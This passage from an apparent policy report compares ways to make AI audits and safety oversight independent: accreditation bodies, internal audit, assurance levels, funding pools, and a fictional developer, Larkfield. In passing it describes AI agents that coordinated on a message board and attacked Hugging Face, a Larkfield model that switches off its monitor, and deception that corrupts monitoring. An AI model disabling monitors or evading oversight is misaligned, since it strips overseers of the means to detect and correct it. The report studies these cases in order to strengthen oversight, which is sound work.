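Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on America's Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It would set standards, accredit AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from auditors whose work was poor. One way to inspect an audit is to give a second auditor the same access and check whether it reaches the same conclusion, much as engineers repeated the pollution measurements in Gujarat.

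An independent overseer can be held accountable for its methods, its conflicts of interest and the tests it skipped without having to reach conclusions that please anyone. If it delays a release, it can publish its reasons and let others criticise them. This largely answers the complaint that independent overseers are accountable to nobody.

The objection that somebody will capture the new body anyway is harder to answer. The PCAOB was meant to be independent of audit firms, but politicians cut its budget and replaced its leadership. Brundage and colleagues propose reducing this risk through several funding sources, board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and a role for more than one government in appointing and removing the board. Involving several governments would make it harder for one to take over, but they would first have to agree on a board, and any of them might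 block an appointment. No design rules out capture, but published methods and repeated audits give outsiders a chance to notice it.

### Internal audit and the protected safety team

Internal audit would change a developer's existing structure less than the other main proposals. Schuett would have internal auditors check, among other things, whether model tests are reliable and whether the company follows its own safety policy. Gomez and colleagues describe the choices a developer would face in setting up an internal audit team.

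| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, the systems around them, or governance | Audits of models bear most directly on danger but go out of date fastest, while audits of governance last longer but can miss technical failures |
| Staffing | Employees, an outside firm, or employees with outside specialists | Employees know the company and keep secrets inside it, while outsiders look more independent |
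| Frequency | Yearly, quarterly, on demand, or continuous | Frequent audits stay current but take up more of everyone's time |
| Access | Anything from organisation charts to model weights | Narrow access leaves auditors relying on the company's word, while wide access makes a leak more damaging |

Gomez and colleagues prefer to staff audits with an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The head can see the most sensitive material and give the specialists only what they need. This is practical, but the specialists then depend on the head's choices. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect much of the sensitive evidence itself.

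They warn against limiting an audit's scope to governance. The credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but hadn't fixed a known weakness in its software. At OpenAI in 2026, an audit of the systems around the models would have had the best chance of finding that some monitors weren't running during the hacking evaluations.

Urgent reviews take six to eight weeks. If one had started on 12 May, when OpenAI's agents began using their message board, it would have finished by 7 July, four days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. But somebody would have had to request it, and staff didn't understand what the messages meant. Continuous automated checks are faster, but they cost more to build and somebody has to check them too.

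Schuett acknowledges that few people know both AI and internal auditing, so developers would have to train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. He also expects that governments will eventually have to regulate. Brundage and colleagues don't consider an internal team, by itself, independent enough to reassure outsiders.

Caputo proposes giving the people who find hazards a separate budget, protection from dismissal, and board approval of appointments. He thinks a committee of directors isn't enough without such protection for staff below it. A protected tester can object on the day a test goes wrong, while an auditor may arrive months later. But these employees would still have nobody outside the company to tell, and Caputo accepts that some outside regulation would remain necessary.

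### Outside audits at four levels

Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to audit the whole company as well as individual models. An auditor who examines only a public model can correctly conclude that it behaves well but miss a riskier model that staff use internally. Similarly, an auditor who examines only a product can approve its security even though thieves can reach the weights of the underlying model. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

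| Level | Typical time and access | What it can still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks, testing several versions of one system | Practice that differs from documents, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | In use |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents, test logs and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
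| AAL-3 | Years, with the right to examine any system or decision | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several teams and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The costs are very uncertain, and the two highest levels need tools that don't yet exist. Apollo's four months at OpenAI match the second level in length, but Apollo is studying only one kind of misbehaviour, while the second level would also cover the company's wider practices.

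The paper has more than 40 authors, several from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence from such a system. Readers therefore have reason to be careful with its cost estimates and optimism, though the paper is more credible because it admits what each level would miss.

The paper's proposed rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than current practice. Lead auditors couldn't own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else would have to disclose theirs. Recent former employees could still help with narrow technical tasks. Audit firms would also have to keep audits separate from consulting and avoid relying heavily on one client. Other fields often limit the fees from one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's total. An AI auditor with six equally large clients would exceed both limits, with about 17% of its fees coming from each, so the paper suggests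 that AI may need a higher limit.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of assessors published an open letter arguing that an embedded assessor shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would have difficulty meeting that standard, because the article also reports that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025.

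### A pool that pays the assessors

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pool into which each leading company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, this would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million each for companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion. The pool would choose the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

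Fifty million dollars would pay for up to 50 second-level audits at the minimum price given by Brundage and colleagues, but there is a shortage of people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety testing of advanced AI. Suppose there are 300, and each second-level audit takes ten of them six months. Auditing six developers once a year would use a tenth of their available time. But a permanent team of 40 at each developer would take 240 of them, leaving only 60 to check anyone's work or invent better tests.

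The shortage of auditors is a good argument against requiring the highest levels of audit now, but not against requiring moderate ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as part-time auditors. That would take time, and rushing it could produce auditors who understand the paperwork better than the models.

They don't recommend one way of paying, because there's little evidence on which works best. Insurers are another possibility, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Their incentive to estimate risk accurately is weaker for a catastrophe that no insurer could cover.

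| | Internal audit | Protected safety team | Outside audits at four levels | Assessment pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseer | The board | Management, with the board's approval | Usually the company, from accredited auditors | The pool |
| Who pays | The company, on a budget the board approves | A separate pot inside the company | The company or others, but only others at AAL-3 | The pool |
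| Who hears the findings | The board | The board | The board, some regulators, and the public in summary | Left open |
| Main gap | No outside recipient | The board can withdraw the protection | Depends on a new body to police auditors | Doesn't settle the terms of access |

A developer could combine all four, but it would still need to give the overseer the power to delay a release, because none of them does.

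### One developer, one change at a time

At Larkfield, a fictional AI developer, the chief executive appointed the head of the safety team, picked the three directors on the board's safety committee, and hires the outside auditor on one-year contracts. He also sets all their budgets and decides which documents they receive.

Shortly before a release, a tester finds that the new model switched off a monitor in 3 of 600 long tasks. The head of safety calls it a rare glitch, and the committee gets one line about it. The auditor, who tested an earlier version, never hears of it.

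| Single change | What becomes harder | What the chief executive can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The head of safety gets a five-year term with for-cause removal | Punishing her for a blunt memo | Cut her budget and keep the memo from the committee |
| The safety team gets a three-year fund | Cancelling the tests that would show how common the behaviour is | Replace her, or leave the results out of the board's papers |
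| The committee and the auditor can see every test result and talk to any tester | Hiding the finding | Count on directors and an auditor who owe him their positions |
| An outside trust chooses the committee, which can hold a release | Getting approval from friends | Keep the committee from learning that there is anything to hold |
| A pool chooses and pays the auditor | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Limit what the auditor sees |

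To see how the changes inside the company combine, suppose a warning has to pass four steps: the team gets the money to investigate, its head reports plainly, the committee sees the report, and the committee acts. Suppose also that each step succeeds 50% of the time while the chief executive controls it and 90% of the time once he no longer does.

| Steps outside his control | Chance that the warning leads to action |
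|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| One | 11% |
| Two | 20% |
| Three | 36% |
| All four | 66% |

The first change adds 5 percentage points and the last adds 29. A company that made one reform and saw little improvement might therefore wrongly conclude that independence doesn't work. The percentages are invented, and real steps affect one another. If the chief executive can no longer fire the head of safety, he may press harder on her budget, and then one change alone achieves even less.

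A separate route to someone outside the company makes action much more likely. Suppose the outside auditor has a 30% chance of finding the problem and getting a regulator to act, whatever happens inside Larkfield. Without internal reforms, the chance that somebody acts rises from 6% to 34%, almost as much as three internal reforms achieve together. With all four internal reforms, it reaches 76%. These gains depend on the auditor having its own access and funding, and on the regulator wanting to hear bad news.

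Even then, about a quarter of the warnings come to nothing, and the calculation leaves out hazards that nobody finds. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it's very hard to make test results informative about situations the testers didn't try. An auditor with a poor test will miss the same things whether or not the auditor is independent.

### What a company can do alone

Larkfield's board could make most of the internal changes at its next meeting. It could create an internal audit team, protect the head of safety, set up the three-year fund and let independent directors choose the auditor. It could also tell employees in writing what they may discuss with an assessor.

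The direct cost would be small for a leading developer. Twenty internal auditors at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. If Larkfield had 2,000 employees and each spent ten hours a year answering auditors' questions, that would take about as much time as ten full-time jobs. Auditors would need the most time from the few people who understand the riskiest systems. Days lost before a release would probably cost far more than the auditors' salaries.

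A board can withdraw oversight powers that an earlier board granted. A company can make withdrawal harder by putting money into an irrevocable trust, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, or by signing an agreement with a state attorney general, as OpenAI did. Without such a commitment, a chief executive who controls the votes can end the company's voluntary promises at any time.

### What needs an industry agreement

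A pool needs several companies to take part, as do minimum contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient assessor. Rotation and limits on job changes also work better when they apply across the industry, since an assessor barred from one developer could otherwise go to that developer's closest partner.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, provide the pool's initial funding. Having a nonprofit run the pool would also reduce antitrust risk. Jointly funding inspections is probably easier to defend in court than agreeing on release dates, so a common hold on releases is poorly suited to a private agreement. Assessors could also agree to refuse contracts that hide redactions. But any developer or assessor can leave a voluntary arrangement, and those that most need checking have the strongest reason to leave.

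### What needs law

Only law can bind a developer that refuses to take part in oversight, make it produce documents and punish it for interfering with an overseer. Law could also protect employees who speak to an approved assessor, not only those who go to a government agency. Brundage and colleagues want some legal protection for auditors too, because a small auditing firm might avoid the riskiest systems for fear that an angry developer would sue. They would limit it to auditors who follow good practice, so that victims can still hold someone responsible.

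Governments could start by requiring an audit before they buy AI for hospitals or the armed forces. That could happen faster than passing a general law, but it wouldn't reach developers that don't sell to governments. If a general law requires many audits before there are enough competent auditors, companies will get quick, shallow audits that satisfy the law.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which standards to audit companies against. Brundage and colleagues note that existing rules generally require a developer to have a safety policy but do little to specify how strict it must be. If Larkfield's policy allows a release whenever a model switches off its monitor in fewer than 1% of tasks, a model that does so in 3 of 600 tasks passes. Even an auditor with a secure job, its own funding and full access would have to report that Larkfield had followed its policy.
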